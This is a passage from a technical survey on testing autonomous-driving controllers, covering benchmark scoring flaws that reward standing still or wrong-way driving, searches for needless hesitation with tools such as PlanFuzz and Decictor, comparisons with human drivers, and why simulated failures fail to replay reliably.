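The condition also creates a loophole, because the controller's own driving affects whether it needs such a long gap. A car already travelling at 25 metres per second can merge into a much shorter one. Under the braking assumptions from the earlier following-distance rule, it needs about 26 metres in front and 26 behind, plus its own length. That is roughly 58 metres, or 2.3 seconds at that speed. If the motorway offers only four-second gaps, a controller that needlessly stops at the end of the slip road can no longer use them, yet it passes because no ten-second gap appears.

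The engineer can close the loophole by defining the condition by what a competent driver could have done from the top of the slip road, much as an oracle checks whether a crash was avoidable. The car is then excused only if the traffic left no usable gap, and not if the car made the gaps unusable by hesitating.

### Why one combined formula can mislead a search

An engineer could join the two requirements with "and" and search for a violation of the combined requirement, whose robustness is the smaller of the two margins. Suppose lorries pass 1.8 metres from the waiting car at short intervals, and then a 14-second gap opens. By the deadline, the car is 3 metres past the lane line in one run and only 2 metres past it in another. The car was slower to go in the second run, but both runs score 1.8 because the clearance from the lorries is the smaller margin.

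The minimum is negative whenever any requirement is violated. If the car is still half a metre short of the line at the deadline, the formula scores −0.5. But until the progress margin falls below 1.8, an optimiser can lower the score only by bringing the lorries closer, so the score guides it towards collisions and not towards hesitation. A tool that stops at its first counterexample may also report a collision every time and never find the hesitation.

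Searching separately for safety violations and progress violations avoids this without excluding any failures, because a run that violates either requirement also violates the two combined. Developers need to repeat both searches after every change to the controller, since the easiest way to fix a collision is often to make the controller wait longer, which can violate the progress requirement.

### Weights, gates and the value of standing still

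Benchmarks that compare planners usually combine progress and safety in a single score. A widely used one is the *PDM Score* (PDMS) of *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark whose first competition drew 143 teams. The planner sees a recorded scene once and proposes a path for the next four seconds. A tracking controller follows the path in a simple simulation while the other vehicles replay the recording. For each scene,

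PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, define the terms:

- **NC** (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object such as a traffic cone, and 1 otherwise.
- **DAC** (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area, and 1 otherwise.
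- **EP** (ego progress) is the distance travelled along the route, as a share of what a reference planner could safely manage.
- **TTC** (time to collision) is 0 if the car comes within 0.9 seconds of hitting something at its current speed and heading, and 1 otherwise.
- **C** (comfort) is 0 if acceleration, jerk or a similar quantity exceeds a limit, and 1 otherwise.

NC and DAC are *gates*, because a zero in either makes the whole score zero. The rest is a weighted average. A stationary car that fails nothing else gets zero for progress and full marks for the other terms, so it scores

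1 × 1 × (0 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 7/12, or about 0.58.

That is more than the 0.5 available to a car that drives perfectly except for hitting a traffic cone. However, maximising the expected score can favour driving even at a high risk of a serious collision. If a planner can either stand still or drive with some chance of an at-fault collision and a perfect score otherwise, driving has the higher expected score as long as the chance of a collision is below 5/12, or about 42%.

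*NAVSIM* reports that the top three places in its competition stayed the same with equal weights. This suggests that the ranking of good planners does not depend much on the weights. However, equal weights raise the score for standing still to 0.67.

The later *extended* score (EPDMS) adds gates for driving direction and traffic lights, and weighted terms for lane keeping and comfort between successive plans. In the formula given in *SparseDriveV2* (2026), progress still has a weight of 5, but the weights now total 16. A stationary car in its own lane would normally pass all the new checks, so its score would rise to 11/16, or 0.69.

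nuPlan, the older benchmark from which NAVSIM takes its data, has a gate for progress too. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, explain that a planner scores zero for the whole scenario if it covers less than 20% of the distance that the human driver covered. *CaRL* (2025) describes this as a check for whether the car is stuck. The weighted terms are 5 for time to collision, 5 for progress, 4 for keeping to the speed limit and 2 for comfort. The table compares three cars that are faultless apart from the fault described.

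| Behaviour | PDMS | EPDMS | nuPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands still | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Covers a quarter of the reference distance | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Covers the full distance but has one close call | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

nuPlan's gate catches the stationary car but has little effect on one that creeps. If the human driver covered 100 metres, a planner that covers 19 scores zero and one that covers 21 scores about 0.75. The gate also makes any movement more attractive than none. A planner with a 90% chance of a collision and a perfect score otherwise has an expected score of 0.1, which beats zero.

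*nuPlan-R* (2025), a version of the benchmark with more realistic traffic, adds an *all-core pass rate*. This is the share of scenarios in which every core measure, such as safety, comfort or efficiency, exceeds 0.5. The car that covers a quarter of the distance would presumably fail this test, because good marks for safety and comfort cannot make up for poor progress.

### Scenes in which the car should hardly move

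A car at a red light should make almost no progress. NAVSIM therefore has a special rule for scenes in which little progress is possible, described in *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026). If neither the tested planner nor the reference planner makes more than 5 metres of valid progress, any path that passes both gates gets full marks for progress. Under this rule, a stationary car at a red light scores 1 instead of 0.58.

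The rule depends on how well the reference planner drives. If the reference could cover 6 metres, a car that stands still scores 0.58, but if the reference could cover only 4.9 metres, the same car scores 1. If the reference planner is too cautious to enter a junction, a tested planner that also waits would score 1, even if a good driver would have entered.

nuPlan compares the planner with the human driver and makes its exception only when the human moved less than 0.1 metres. Suppose the human crept forward by one metre in a queue. A planner that leaves the car where it is has covered less than 20% of that distance, so it scores zero, although nobody would object to its driving. NAVSIM would probably give the same behaviour full marks.

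The human driver is also an awkward standard on open roads. Dauner and colleagues point out that nuPlan's human drivers often exceeded the speed limit, so a planner that obeys the limit can hardly get a full progress score. Their planner scored 90 to 92 out of 100 on that measure. A planner also cannot check nuPlan's progress gate while driving, because it has no record of what the human did.

The choice of scenes also affects which faults a benchmark can detect. *NAVSIM* removes scenes in which a car that holds its speed and heading scores more than 0.8. When the car starts at rest, holding its speed means standing still, so the filter removes scenes in which waiting gets a full score and keeps those in which it gets 0.58. It also removes scenes in which the human driver scores below 0.8. On the training scenes that remain, the constant-speed car averages 22%, down from 79% before filtering,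 while the human averages 95%. The filter makes the benchmark harder for a planner that does nothing, but less able to detect one that sets off when it should wait at a red light.

The extended score, as described in Autoware Foundation's *epdms metrics* documentation, keeps the 5-metre threshold and ignores failures that the human driver also committed in the same scene. This avoids penalising a planner for some errors in the map or the recording, but it could also hide bad habits that the planner shares with the human.

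### Reporting the parts separately

Another option is to report the measures separately. *Planning-aligned Token Compression for Long-Context Autonomous Driving* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for junctions, where the car has to stop when required and proceed when appropriate. At an all-way stop, for example, the car has to remember which vehicle arrived first. The paper's planner went at the right time in 68.3% of cases, compared with about 62% for similar planners with less selective memories. It also reduced the rate of rolling through without stopping by 22%. Because both measures improved, the planner cannot simply have become more likely to go.

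With separate measures, one controller is clearly better than another if it is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. It is then said to *dominate* the other, and the controllers that nothing dominates form the *Pareto front*. Imagine four controllers tested on the same 10,000 merges:

- A has 10 collisions and takes 6 seconds to merge on average.
- B has 12 collisions and takes 9 seconds.
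- C has 2 collisions and takes 20 seconds.
- D never moves and has no collisions.

A dominates B, so a developer can discard B. The other three are all on the Pareto front, including D, which never moves. D has no collisions, so only another controller with no collisions could dominate it. The front shows how much extra time each gain in safety takes, but a developer still has to set a minimum for progress to exclude the stationary car.

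Elayan and Kontar (2026), in *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving*, used recordings of automated cars in Washington, D.C. to score each moment of driving on safety, efficiency and smoothness (which they call interaction). They found that only 43 moments, or 0.23%, were Pareto-optimal, and interpret this as evidence that cars rarely do well on all three at once.

The percentage is weak evidence for that. It implies about 18,700 moments, and if the three scores were independent random numbers, about 55 of those moments would be Pareto-optimal. The method also compares moments in different traffic, so a car on an open road can dominate one at a busy junction that had no better option. Comparing controllers on identical scenarios avoids that problem.

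Even separate columns can mislead when each is an average over many scenes. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against calculating PDMS from averaged columns. Suppose a car drives one scene perfectly and causes a collision in another, where it gets zero for progress and time to collision. Its PDMS is 1 in the first scene and 0 in the second, so its average is 0.5. Putting the averages of the separate terms into the formula gives 0.29 instead.

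### When planners train on the score

Developers now use PDMS to train planners as well as to compare them. In September 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested whether a higher score still means better driving when planners are trained to maximise it.

NAVSIM records whether a car drives into oncoming traffic, but gives this measure no weight in its overall score, PDMS. Dauner and colleagues explain that early versions of such measures had technical problems or little effect on the results. Zhu and colleagues tested this omission first, using 42 pairs of paths in 37 difficult scenes. One path in each pair followed the route, and the other had the same speeds but ran up to 3.5 metres to one side, in an oncoming lane. Both paths passed the score's gates and made nearly equal progress. The wrong-way paths went an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic, yet the average scores differed by only 0.00002.

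Giving direction a weight of 5 would have lowered the wrong-way scores by 0.28 on average, while making it a gate would have lowered them by 0.80. With a weight, a car can still make up for driving on the wrong side by scoring well elsewhere. The same weakness allows a stationary car to score 0.58.

Zhu and colleagues then compared planners before and after optimisation. Most of the planners first learned to imitate human drivers, then trained by reinforcement learning on PDMS or a similar reward. DiffusionDrive's second version also used reinforcement learning, but its comparison covers the whole upgrade, not reinforcement learning alone. In the table, a direction score of 1 means no significant driving against traffic, and *heading jitter* measures how much the planned path wobbles, in radians.

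| Planner | PDMS | Direction | Heading jitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller version | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive, larger version | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

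Both versions of ReCogDrive and the new DiffusionDrive scored higher but kept to the correct direction less well and planned much less smoothly. Qwen-Drive's small change on the direction measure could be chance. NoRD improved on all three measures, which shows that training on the score need not make the unmeasured behaviour worse, though NoRD started from a much lower score and so had more room for ordinary improvements.

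The jitter figures overstate the loss of smoothness because they measure the path that the planner requested, and the tracking controller smooths out much of the wobble before the simulator scores the motion. In the smaller version of ReCogDrive, the average peak acceleration in the plan rose from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared, but in the simulated car it rose only from 0.88 to 1.20. Such changes barely affect the comfort term, which only 0.14% of the evaluations failed.

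The smoothing matters more when the planner keeps replanning. Zhu and colleagues ran 288 closed-loop scenes, once with the tracking controller and once with the car placed exactly where the plan put it. With the controller, reinforcement learning raised Qwen-Drive's score by 0.14 and reduced the number of scenes in which it left the road from 66 to 27. Without the controller, reinforcement learning lowered the score by 0.39 and raised the number of such scenes from 26 to 111. Both versions of ReCogDrive showed the same reversal in score, while NoRD improved in both settings. These results show that a gain can depend on which controller executes the plan. They do not show that the planners became worse on the road, because a real car has a tracking controller.

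Zhu and colleagues also examined what a gain in progress means. A path that fails a gate gets zero for progress however far the car went, so

average progress = share of scenes that pass the gates × average progress in those scenes.

NoRD's average progress rose by 0.091 after reinforcement learning, mainly because the share of scenes it passed rose from 81.7% to 92.3%. Progress within the passed scenes hardly changed, from 0.846 to 0.847, and its planned paths became slightly slower and 0.66 metres shorter on average. Average progress alone could make this gain in safety look like bolder driving, so Zhu and colleagues advise researchers to report progress together with the safety constraints that govern its score.

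## Searching for over-caution

A simulator can detect a collision from the positions of two vehicles, but to detect a needless stop it must also determine whether the car could safely have kept going. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) includes a typical case in which the car-following formula IDM drives a car towards an intersection where another vehicle is going straight ahead. The car brakes early and its motion oscillates, although the other vehicle is still far enough away. A collision check passes the run because the two vehicles never touch.

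Some tools add a coarse check on progress. *Txt2Sce* (2025), which generates scenarios from written reports, fails a car that never starts or never completes its route. This would catch a car that waits forever at the end of the slip road, but not one that hesitates for 20 seconds and then goes. It would also fail a car whose route was blocked.

A finer oracle must compare the run with a baseline. Researchers have used the controller's behaviour in a nearly identical scenario, its behaviour in a harder scenario, and the behaviour of human drivers.

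### Objects that should not matter

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) describe a video in which traffic cones that did not block the road held up a Waymo car for more than ten minutes. They built a tool, PlanFuzz, to find such faults in planners. They were concerned about security, because an attacker could leave cardboard boxes or park bicycles near a road to make driverless cars stop.

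The planner would also stop for a box directly in front of the car, but that stop would be correct. Wan and colleagues therefore wrote *planning invariants*, which limit where the added objects may be and how they may move. Within these limits, ordinary driving norms do not justify abandoning the planner's decision, so a stop counts as needless.

One of the faults was in Apollo's lane-following code. The code added a buffer of 0.4 metres to the obstacles on each side, measured the width left between them, and treated the lane as blocked if this was less than the car's width of 2.11 metres. It applied the buffer even to objects outside the lane. In a lane 2.8 metres wide with a box just outside each edge, the car would fit with about 35 centimetres to spare on either side, but the code would compute 2.8 − 0.8 = 2.0 metres and treat the lane as blocked.

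A planner's output is usually just a decision to go or stop, which gives a search little guidance. PlanFuzz uses the planner's source code to measure how close the current decision is to changing. In the example, a natural measure is the computed width minus the car's width, a difference that shrinks as the boxes move closer to the lane.

PlanFuzz found nine faults in three planners from Apollo and Autoware, another open-source system. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one caused an emergency stop. In one case, the car gave up a necessary lane change because of a vehicle behind it that was not going to change lanes. Wan and colleagues checked the findings by hand and found no false alarms. The method's main drawback is that it needs the source code, which an outside tester rarely has.

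### Decictor

*Decictor* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea but needs only the recorded motion of the vehicles. It starts from a scenario in which people have confirmed that the car takes the best path. It then changes the surroundings in ways that should leave this path open, and checks whether the car still takes it.

To add a vehicle, Decictor builds its route in steps of two seconds:

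1. It works out where the new vehicle could get to during the step, given limits on its speed and steering.
2. It removes the area that the ego vehicle drove through during the same two seconds of the original run, and the areas that the other vehicles used.
3. It picks a random point in what remains, and gives up on the vehicle if nothing remains.

The tool can also add traffic cones, and it can remove or replace objects that it added earlier. It never removes anything from the original scenario, because that might open up a better path.

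Cheng and colleagues tested these changes by replaying the car's original motion in each new scenario. The car completed its task in 97.9% of them, which is good evidence that the original path was still usable, at least in the simulator.

The *consistency check* then compares the new path with the old one. Decictor divides the map into 2-metre squares and lists the squares that each path crosses. It divides the number of squares that both paths cross by the number that at least one path crosses, and calls the paths consistent if the result is above 0.6. If each path crosses 50 squares and they share 40, the result is 40/60 = 0.67 and the car passes. If they share only 30, the result is 30/70 = 0.43 and the car has made a non-optimal decision.

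That ratio was a poor guide for the search. When Cheng and colleagues used it as the score, the tool found 35.0 non-optimal scenarios, about the same as with random selection (35.4). Small changes of path often stay within the same squares, which leaves the ratio unchanged. Decictor's actual score adds the average distance between the new path and the old one to a measure of how much the car's speed, acceleration and heading have changed. The second measure can register a slight swerve or loss of speed before the path changes much. Either one alone raised the number of scenarios found to about 48, and both together raised it to 63.9.

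These tests used Apollo in six scenarios, such as a left turn and a U-turn, with a four-hour search in each. The table gives totals over the six scenarios, averaged over ten repetitions.

| Method | Non-optimal scenarios found | Confirmed by every researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Decictor | 63.9 | 38.7 |
| Decictor's changes with random selection | 35.4 | 20.9 |
| Unrestricted random changes | 16.7 | 9.5 |
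| BehAVExplor, the most successful of seven safety-testing tools | 17.2 | 8.4 |

The best baseline found 35.4 scenarios and already uses Decictor's method of changing scenarios, which keeps the original path open. That method therefore roughly doubled the number found, and the search feedback added another 80%. Tools that look for crashes missed most of these scenarios.

The last column shows that the automatic check is unreliable, so an engineer would still have to review the results by hand. The researchers unanimously agreed with the check in about 61% of cases. They confirmed all of its findings in the lane-following scenario, but only 1.1 out of 5.8 in another.

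More than half of the non-optimal decisions came from misjudging static obstacles or the space between them. In one example, Apollo treated a lane 3.5 metres wide as impassable because of two obstacles near a junction exit, and took a worse path from the next lane. Another 12% came from excessive caution about vehicles behind the car.

Decictor compares the paths a car takes but not their timing. A car that stops for a minute and then continues along the original path crosses the same squares, so Decictor does not flag the stop. It also discards runs in which the car never finishes, because other tools can detect those with a time limit. Decictor therefore searches for needless detours and would miss most needless waiting on a slip road, where there is only one path to take.

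### A wider gap should not be harder

If a car merges safely ahead of a vehicle 40 metres away, it should also merge when the vehicle is 60 metres away and everything else is the same. A tester can check this *monotonicity* requirement without knowing the smallest gap the car should accept.

In July 2025, Li and colleagues applied this idea to eight open autopilots, their term for complete driving controllers. Apollo, Autoware and the autopilots of two simulators, Carla and LGSVL, consist of separate modules. InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive are neural networks that drive from sensor data. They tested the autopilots in four types of scenario: merging at a yield sign, changing lanes, crossing an intersection with yield signs, and crossing one with traffic lights. In each, a vehicle with priority approaches the point where its route meets the ego vehicle's, and a third vehicle is stationary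 on the ego vehicle's route beyond that point.

Let *T* be the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the meeting point if it accelerates, and *v* its speed when it gets there. The approaching vehicle is *x_a* metres from the point and travels at the speed limit *V*. The stationary vehicle is *x_f* metres beyond the point. The car can safely go if

T ≤ x_a / V and (braking distance from v) ≤ x_f.

For example, a car 10 metres from the point, travelling at 5 metres per second and accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, arrives after 1.53 seconds at 8.1 metres per second. If the speed limit is 15 metres per second, the other vehicle has to be at least 23 metres away. If the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it also needs 6.5 metres of clear road beyond the point. These conditions ignore vehicle length and the time a merging car needs to get up to speed, so a tester should not call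 a car over-cautious for waiting when it only just meets them.

Li and colleagues call an autopilot *rational* if passing a test means it also passes every easier one. A test becomes easier as x_a or x_f increases. If an autopilot is rational, testers can concentrate on the hardest cases it could still handle and infer the results of the rest.

They also warn against *false acceptance*, which means passing a car that has not shown it can handle the situation. In their example, a car and another vehicle approach a merge at the same constant speed, and they collide only if their distances from the merge differ by 10 metres or less. A car that ignores traffic will pass most of these tests by luck.

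The percentages in the table are shares of the tests that Li and colleagues ran. They chose these tests to explore the limits of safe driving, so the percentages are not failure rates on the road.

| Scenario class | Went when it was slightly too late | Had a safety failure in an easier test | Waited when it could safely have gone | Never went, from at least some starting states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
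| Merge at a yield sign | all eight autopilots, 0.8% to 31.5% | InterFuser 1.7%, Transfuser 4.2%, LMDrive 4.9% | Apollo 12.7% | none |
| Lane change | four, 10.5% to 29.4% | Apollo 3.9%, InterFuser 3.8% | none | Autoware, Carla, MILE, Transfuser, LMDrive |
| Intersection with yield signs | seven, 47.5% to 71.5% | none | none | none |
| Intersection with traffic lights | four, 6.7% to 27.9% | MILE 7.3% | none | Carla, Transfuser |

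The most common fault was a *transition failure*, in which the autopilot goes when the other vehicle is slightly too close. These failures occur at the boundary between waiting and going, where timing has to be precise. Five of the eight autopilots were not rational. LGSVL and LMDrive also failed every test at some intersections. LGSVL caused accidents or broke traffic rules, while LMDrive's failures were partly due to taking the wrong road.

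Only Apollo showed what Li and colleagues call *irrational overcaution*, by waiting in 12.7% of the merging tests although it had room to go. The last column shows a more extreme form of the same fault, in which several autopilots did not go from some or all of the starting positions, however far away the other vehicles were. (The results table lists five such autopilots for lane changes, while the text of the study names three.) An autopilot that never goes satisfies monotonicity, so Li and colleagues could detect this fault only because their formula also determines when the car could have gone.

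LMDrive failed a related test. With one vehicle 35 metres from the merge, it went first. When Li and colleagues added a second vehicle 45 metres away, LMDrive waited for both to pass. The second vehicle was behind the first, so it should not have affected whether LMDrive could go first.

Comparisons of this kind assume that an autopilot behaves consistently when a test starts in the middle of a manoeuvre. Li and colleagues call this property *determinacy*, and none of the eight autopilots had it when accelerating. In one test, the Carla autopilot started 11 metres from an intersection at 5 metres per second, reached 6.3 metres per second after 2.7 metres, and crossed safely. When a new test began from that second state, with the other vehicle in the corresponding position, the autopilot accelerated less and crashed. Seven of the eight also lacked determinacy when braking. Apollo needed 26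 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when it started at that speed than when it had already slowed to that speed from 30.

For a fair monotonicity test, the car has to start from the same position and at the same speed in both the 40-metre and 60-metre runs. Repeating each run would also help to separate a real reversal from random variation.

### Comparison with human drivers

Human driving provides a standard that is independent of the controller. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware, in a simulation of the University of Michigan's Mcity test track. They ran 783 test cases three times each to examine 14 competencies, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in, and Autoware passed six of the 14.

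A pass means only that the car never collided, so a car cannot fail this test through caution alone. The companion paper on the method, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), scores each test case as one if there is a crash and zero otherwise.

Liu and colleagues sort collision-free runs into five bands. The limits of each band depend on the manoeuvre, and the table lists some of them.

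| Measure | Aggressive | Assertive | Normal | Conservative | Ultra-conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time gap to the vehicle ahead at steady speed | under 0.5 s | 0.5–0.9 s | 0.9–2.2 s | 2.2–3 s | over 3 s |
| Delay in moving off after the vehicle ahead | under 0.3 s | 0.3–0.8 s | 0.8–2 s | 2–3.5 s | over 3.5 s |
| Distance left after stopping behind a vehicle | under 0 m | 0–1 m | 1–3 m | 3–5 m | over 5 m |
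| Time between one road user leaving a shared space and the other entering it | under 1 s | 1–1.5 s | 1.5–2 s | 2–5 s | 5 s or more |
| Time to regain speed after a cut-in | under 4 s | 4–8 s | 8–16 s | 16–30 s | 30 s or more |

When another vehicle cut in, Autoware over-reacted in 81% of runs, and nearly all of these over-reactions were in the ultra-conservative band. The 81% figure combines two measures that gave different results. About 92% of runs were conservative or ultra-conservative when measured by how close in time the vehicles came to colliding, but only half were when measured by how much of the original gap remained.

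Autoware braked at about 2 metres per second squared in every run, whether the situation required 0.1 or nearly 5. It over-reacted because it responded much the same way to every cut-in, and most needed less braking. The delay was small, since the car always regained its speed within the normal human range.

The evidence of over-caution is stronger in tests where Autoware followed another vehicle. At steady speed, its median time gap was 8.5 seconds, which is 68 metres at 8 metres per second. Liu and colleagues cite an average of 1.42 seconds for human drivers on highways. After the vehicle ahead stopped, Autoware always left a gap of more than 7 metres.

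At crosswalks, the car never hit a pedestrian but usually waited several seconds after the pedestrian had gone. The published share of ultra-conservative runs is slightly misleading because it includes 37 runs, out of 150, in which the test ended before the car entered the crossing. The car still waited at least two seconds in 91% of the other 113 runs.

Despite this caution, Autoware was still unsafe in some scenarios. It hit pedestrians who crossed away from a crosswalk in 79% of runs, and it collided in 8 of 120 runs when merging into a roundabout. In all 27 collision-free merging runs where the other vehicle reached the shared space, Autoware let it pass and entered 4.5 to 6.1 seconds later.

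Another test placed a stopped vehicle partly across the lane. Autoware stopped in 168 of 252 runs, almost always more than 5 metres away. The bands measure only this distance, so they do not show whether the car could have driven round the vehicle.

Some of the limits between bands are also debatable. Liu and colleagues based some on traffic studies and set others by engineering judgement. They cite driving manuals that recommend a gap of 3 seconds, yet their ultra-conservative band begins there. They also cite a study in which more than 2 seconds between road users counts as normal interaction, but they class such gaps as conservative in their table. A run just outside the normal band is therefore weak evidence of a fault. Autoware's gap of 8.5 seconds would be excessive under any of these standards.

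### Searching for the longest needless delay

None of these studies searched directly for the longest delay. Decictor maximises changes in path and behaviour, Li and colleagues explored a range of distances, and Liu and colleagues sampled test cases at several levels of risk. But an engineer can turn each comparison into a search objective of the same form:

maximise T(x) − T_ref(x), subject to a safe way forward in scenario x.

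T(x) is the time the controller takes to complete the manoeuvre, or the full time limit if it never does. T_ref(x) is the time taken in the comparison run, which must also show that the manoeuvre can be completed safely.

| Comparison | Delay to maximise | Evidence that the car could have gone |
|---|---|---|
| Related scenario | extra time compared with the original run | the original motion, replayed among the added objects, is still safe |
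| Wider gap | extra time compared with the narrower gap | the car merged safely into the narrower gap |
| Human driving | extra time compared with a model of a competent driver | the model completes the same scenario safely |

The definition of "safe" has to include a margin. Suppose the car on the slip road normally merges after 6 seconds, and the search adds a parked van beside its path. With the van in one position, the car takes 20 seconds, a delay of 14, and the replayed merge clears the van by 1.5 metres. With the van closer, the car never merges within the 60-second limit. The delay is now 54 seconds, but the replayed merge clears the van by only 10 centimetres. Without a margin, the search would rank the second scenario higher because of its longer delay, even though stopping was reasonable there. A search for delay will tend towards roads that are barely open, a problem similar to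 that of adversaries that cause unavoidable crashes. Cheng and colleagues treat any distance over 0.5 metres from an obstacle as safe.

Delay can also be a flat score, because runs in which the car merges promptly all score close to zero and runs in which it never merges all score the maximum. If the controller's code is available, the search can use PlanFuzz's measure of how close the decision is to changing. If the controller is a black box, the search can add smaller signs of hesitation to the score, such as early braking or lost speed, much as Decictor's score includes changes in behaviour.

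The wider-gap comparison suits a two-stage search. The first stage finds the smallest gap into which the car merges safely, and the second looks for larger gaps in which the car waits instead. The search can start from a merge that left plenty of room, to avoid the dispute about margins.

### When waiting may be right

A controller may have a reason to wait that the comparison leaves out. Liu and colleagues report a run in which Autoware had a green light for a left turn but stopped in the intersection, blocking the traffic behind it. The stop was unnecessary in hindsight, but Autoware was yielding to a vehicle on the crossing road that it predicted would keep going. That vehicle faced a red light, and Autoware's prediction module did not use traffic lights.

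In a test on the real track with simulated traffic, Autoware again had a green light, but this time another vehicle ran the red. Autoware slowed down but still collided, and Liu and colleagues say that a more proactive manoeuvre could have avoided the crash. A replay that uses the other vehicle's actual path therefore has the same hindsight problem as a search for a way to escape a crash.

A fairer oracle would simulate many plausible continuations from the moment the car decides to wait. If going would cause a collision in 3 out of 100, waiting was probably reasonable, even if the other vehicle stopped in the run the search found. If going is safe in all of them, including those where the other driver behaves badly, there is much stronger evidence that the car was over-cautious. The result still depends on a good model of what other drivers might do.

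Uncertain perception is another possible reason. A sensor may estimate a vehicle's speed less accurately at 60 metres than at 40, which could justify more caution at the longer distance. The tests of Decictor and the simulated tests of Autoware.Universe gave the software the true positions of other road users, so sensor error cannot explain the caution they found. For the same reason, they do not show how cautious either system would be with real sensors.

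Comparing a controller with human drivers can make it seem over-cautious when it is not, because people may drive too boldly. A search that maximises the difference between the controller and an average driver will favour situations in which people take risks, such as squeezing into a short gap, where the controller may be right to wait. An engineer can reduce this problem by using a model of a careful driver, and by counting only delays that are longer than people normally take and longer than learners are advised to take.

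The other two comparisons can miss a controller that is consistently timid. If a car always stops at the end of the slip road, neither adding a parked van nor widening the gap changes its behaviour. Decictor partly avoids this problem because people first confirm that the original path is the best one, but they don't check the time taken. The search therefore needs at least one outside standard, such as the formula that Li and colleagues use or a human driver's time.

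A search for over-caution also needs easy scenarios, which safety tests tend to leave out. Li and colleagues classify a test as irrelevant if the car can pass without changing its speed, and Liu and colleagues exclude "trivial" cases that need only a routine manoeuvre. These cases are little help in testing whether a car can avoid a crash, but they are among the most useful for finding over-caution, because a car that stops for a vehicle 200 metres away could almost certainly have gone.

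## From a simulated failure to a repair or a safety claim

After a search finds a crash or a needless wait, an engineer has to find the cause, change the controller and check that the change worked. The obvious first step is to rerun the scenario, but the outcome is not always the same.

### Why a replay can end differently

Apollo's modules run in parallel and exchange messages, and the planning module works from the latest messages it has received. If the computer is slightly busier in the second run, the planner may use a position that is 50 milliseconds older, and a car at 25 metres per second covers 1.25 metres in that time. On the slip road, that could turn a narrow merge into a crash, or the reverse.

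In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often simulated collisions recur when the same scenario is rerun. They ran 6,158 scenarios from eight test generators, of which 658 ended in a collision, and then reran each scenario nine times. Each rerun reproduced 86% to 91% of the collisions, but only 471 (72%) recurred in all nine reruns.

In one scenario, Apollo drives around a stationary car and approaches another that is waiting at a red light. In 16 of 20 runs it stopped well behind the waiting car. In the other four it pulled alongside, turned left from a lane meant for going straight on, and hit the car. With a failure rate of one in five, an unrepaired controller has an 80% chance of passing a single rerun, so one clean run after a repair is very weak evidence that the repair worked. It takes 14 clean runs in a row to bring the probability that an unrepaired controller would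 pass them all below 5%.

Apollo's planner is deterministic when it runs alone: the same inputs always produce the same path. *DeFT* uses this to turn an unreliable test of the whole system into a repeatable test of the planner:

1. It records the messages that the modules exchange during the original run.
2. For each path the planner produced, it estimates which messages the planner had read. They must have appeared before the path did, recent ones are more likely, and the planner never goes back to an older message than it used last time.
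3. It feeds the reconstructed inputs to the planner alone and compares the new path with the original.

*DeFT* exactly reproduced 224,888 of 231,463 planned paths (97%), while rerunning the whole system reproduced about 1,100 on average. It also recovered the faulty path every time in all 658 collision cases. Recording the inputs inside the planner would be simpler, but Huai and colleagues found that this added about 50 milliseconds to a typical response of 220 milliseconds, which changes the timing that an engineer is trying to preserve.

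A *DeFT* test fails if the planner produces the faulty path again and passes if it produces a different one, even though that path may lead to another crash. The test is also open-loop, because the later inputs come from a run that the old planner drove. It is good for studying the original fault, but only new closed-loop runs can show whether the repaired car gets through safely.

### Narrowing down the cause

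A counterexample usually contains details unrelated to the failure. An engineer can remove the other vehicles one at a time, or move their speeds closer to ordinary values, and keep each change if the crash still happens. For example, if a car joining from a slip road hits the first of two lorries, and still hits it after the second is removed, the second was irrelevant. When a failure occurs in only one run in five, each change needs many reruns, because a single run without an irrelevant vehicle will often avoid the crash by chance and make that vehicle appear to be the cause.

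The next task is to find the module at fault. Huai and colleagues check whether the car was following its plan when the violation occurred. If the planned path led to the collision, they blame the planner. That seems premature in some cases, since the path may have been reasonable given the predicted motion of the other car. One way to check is to replace the prediction with the other car's actual motion and run the planner again. If the new path is safe, the prediction module needs the repair.

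### What differs on the road

A failure that recurs reliably in one simulator may not occur on a road, and the simulator cannot reproduce some of the failures that do occur there.

The difference in vehicle motion is the easiest to quantify. In the earlier stopping example, the car braked at 6 metres per second squared and stopped 3.75 metres short of an obstacle 30 metres away. If the real car can brake at only 5 metres per second squared on a damp road, it needs exactly 30 metres to stop, leaving no margin.

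Sensors are harder to simulate. Many simulators give the planner the true position of every vehicle, so they can't reproduce the sudden braking for non-existent objects that Zoox's test drivers reported. Other drivers are even harder to simulate. A lorry driver who sees a car on the slip road may slow down, speed up or change lane. If a simulated crash happens only after one particular response, its realism depends on how well the simulator models people, as does the accuracy of the failure probabilities discussed earlier.

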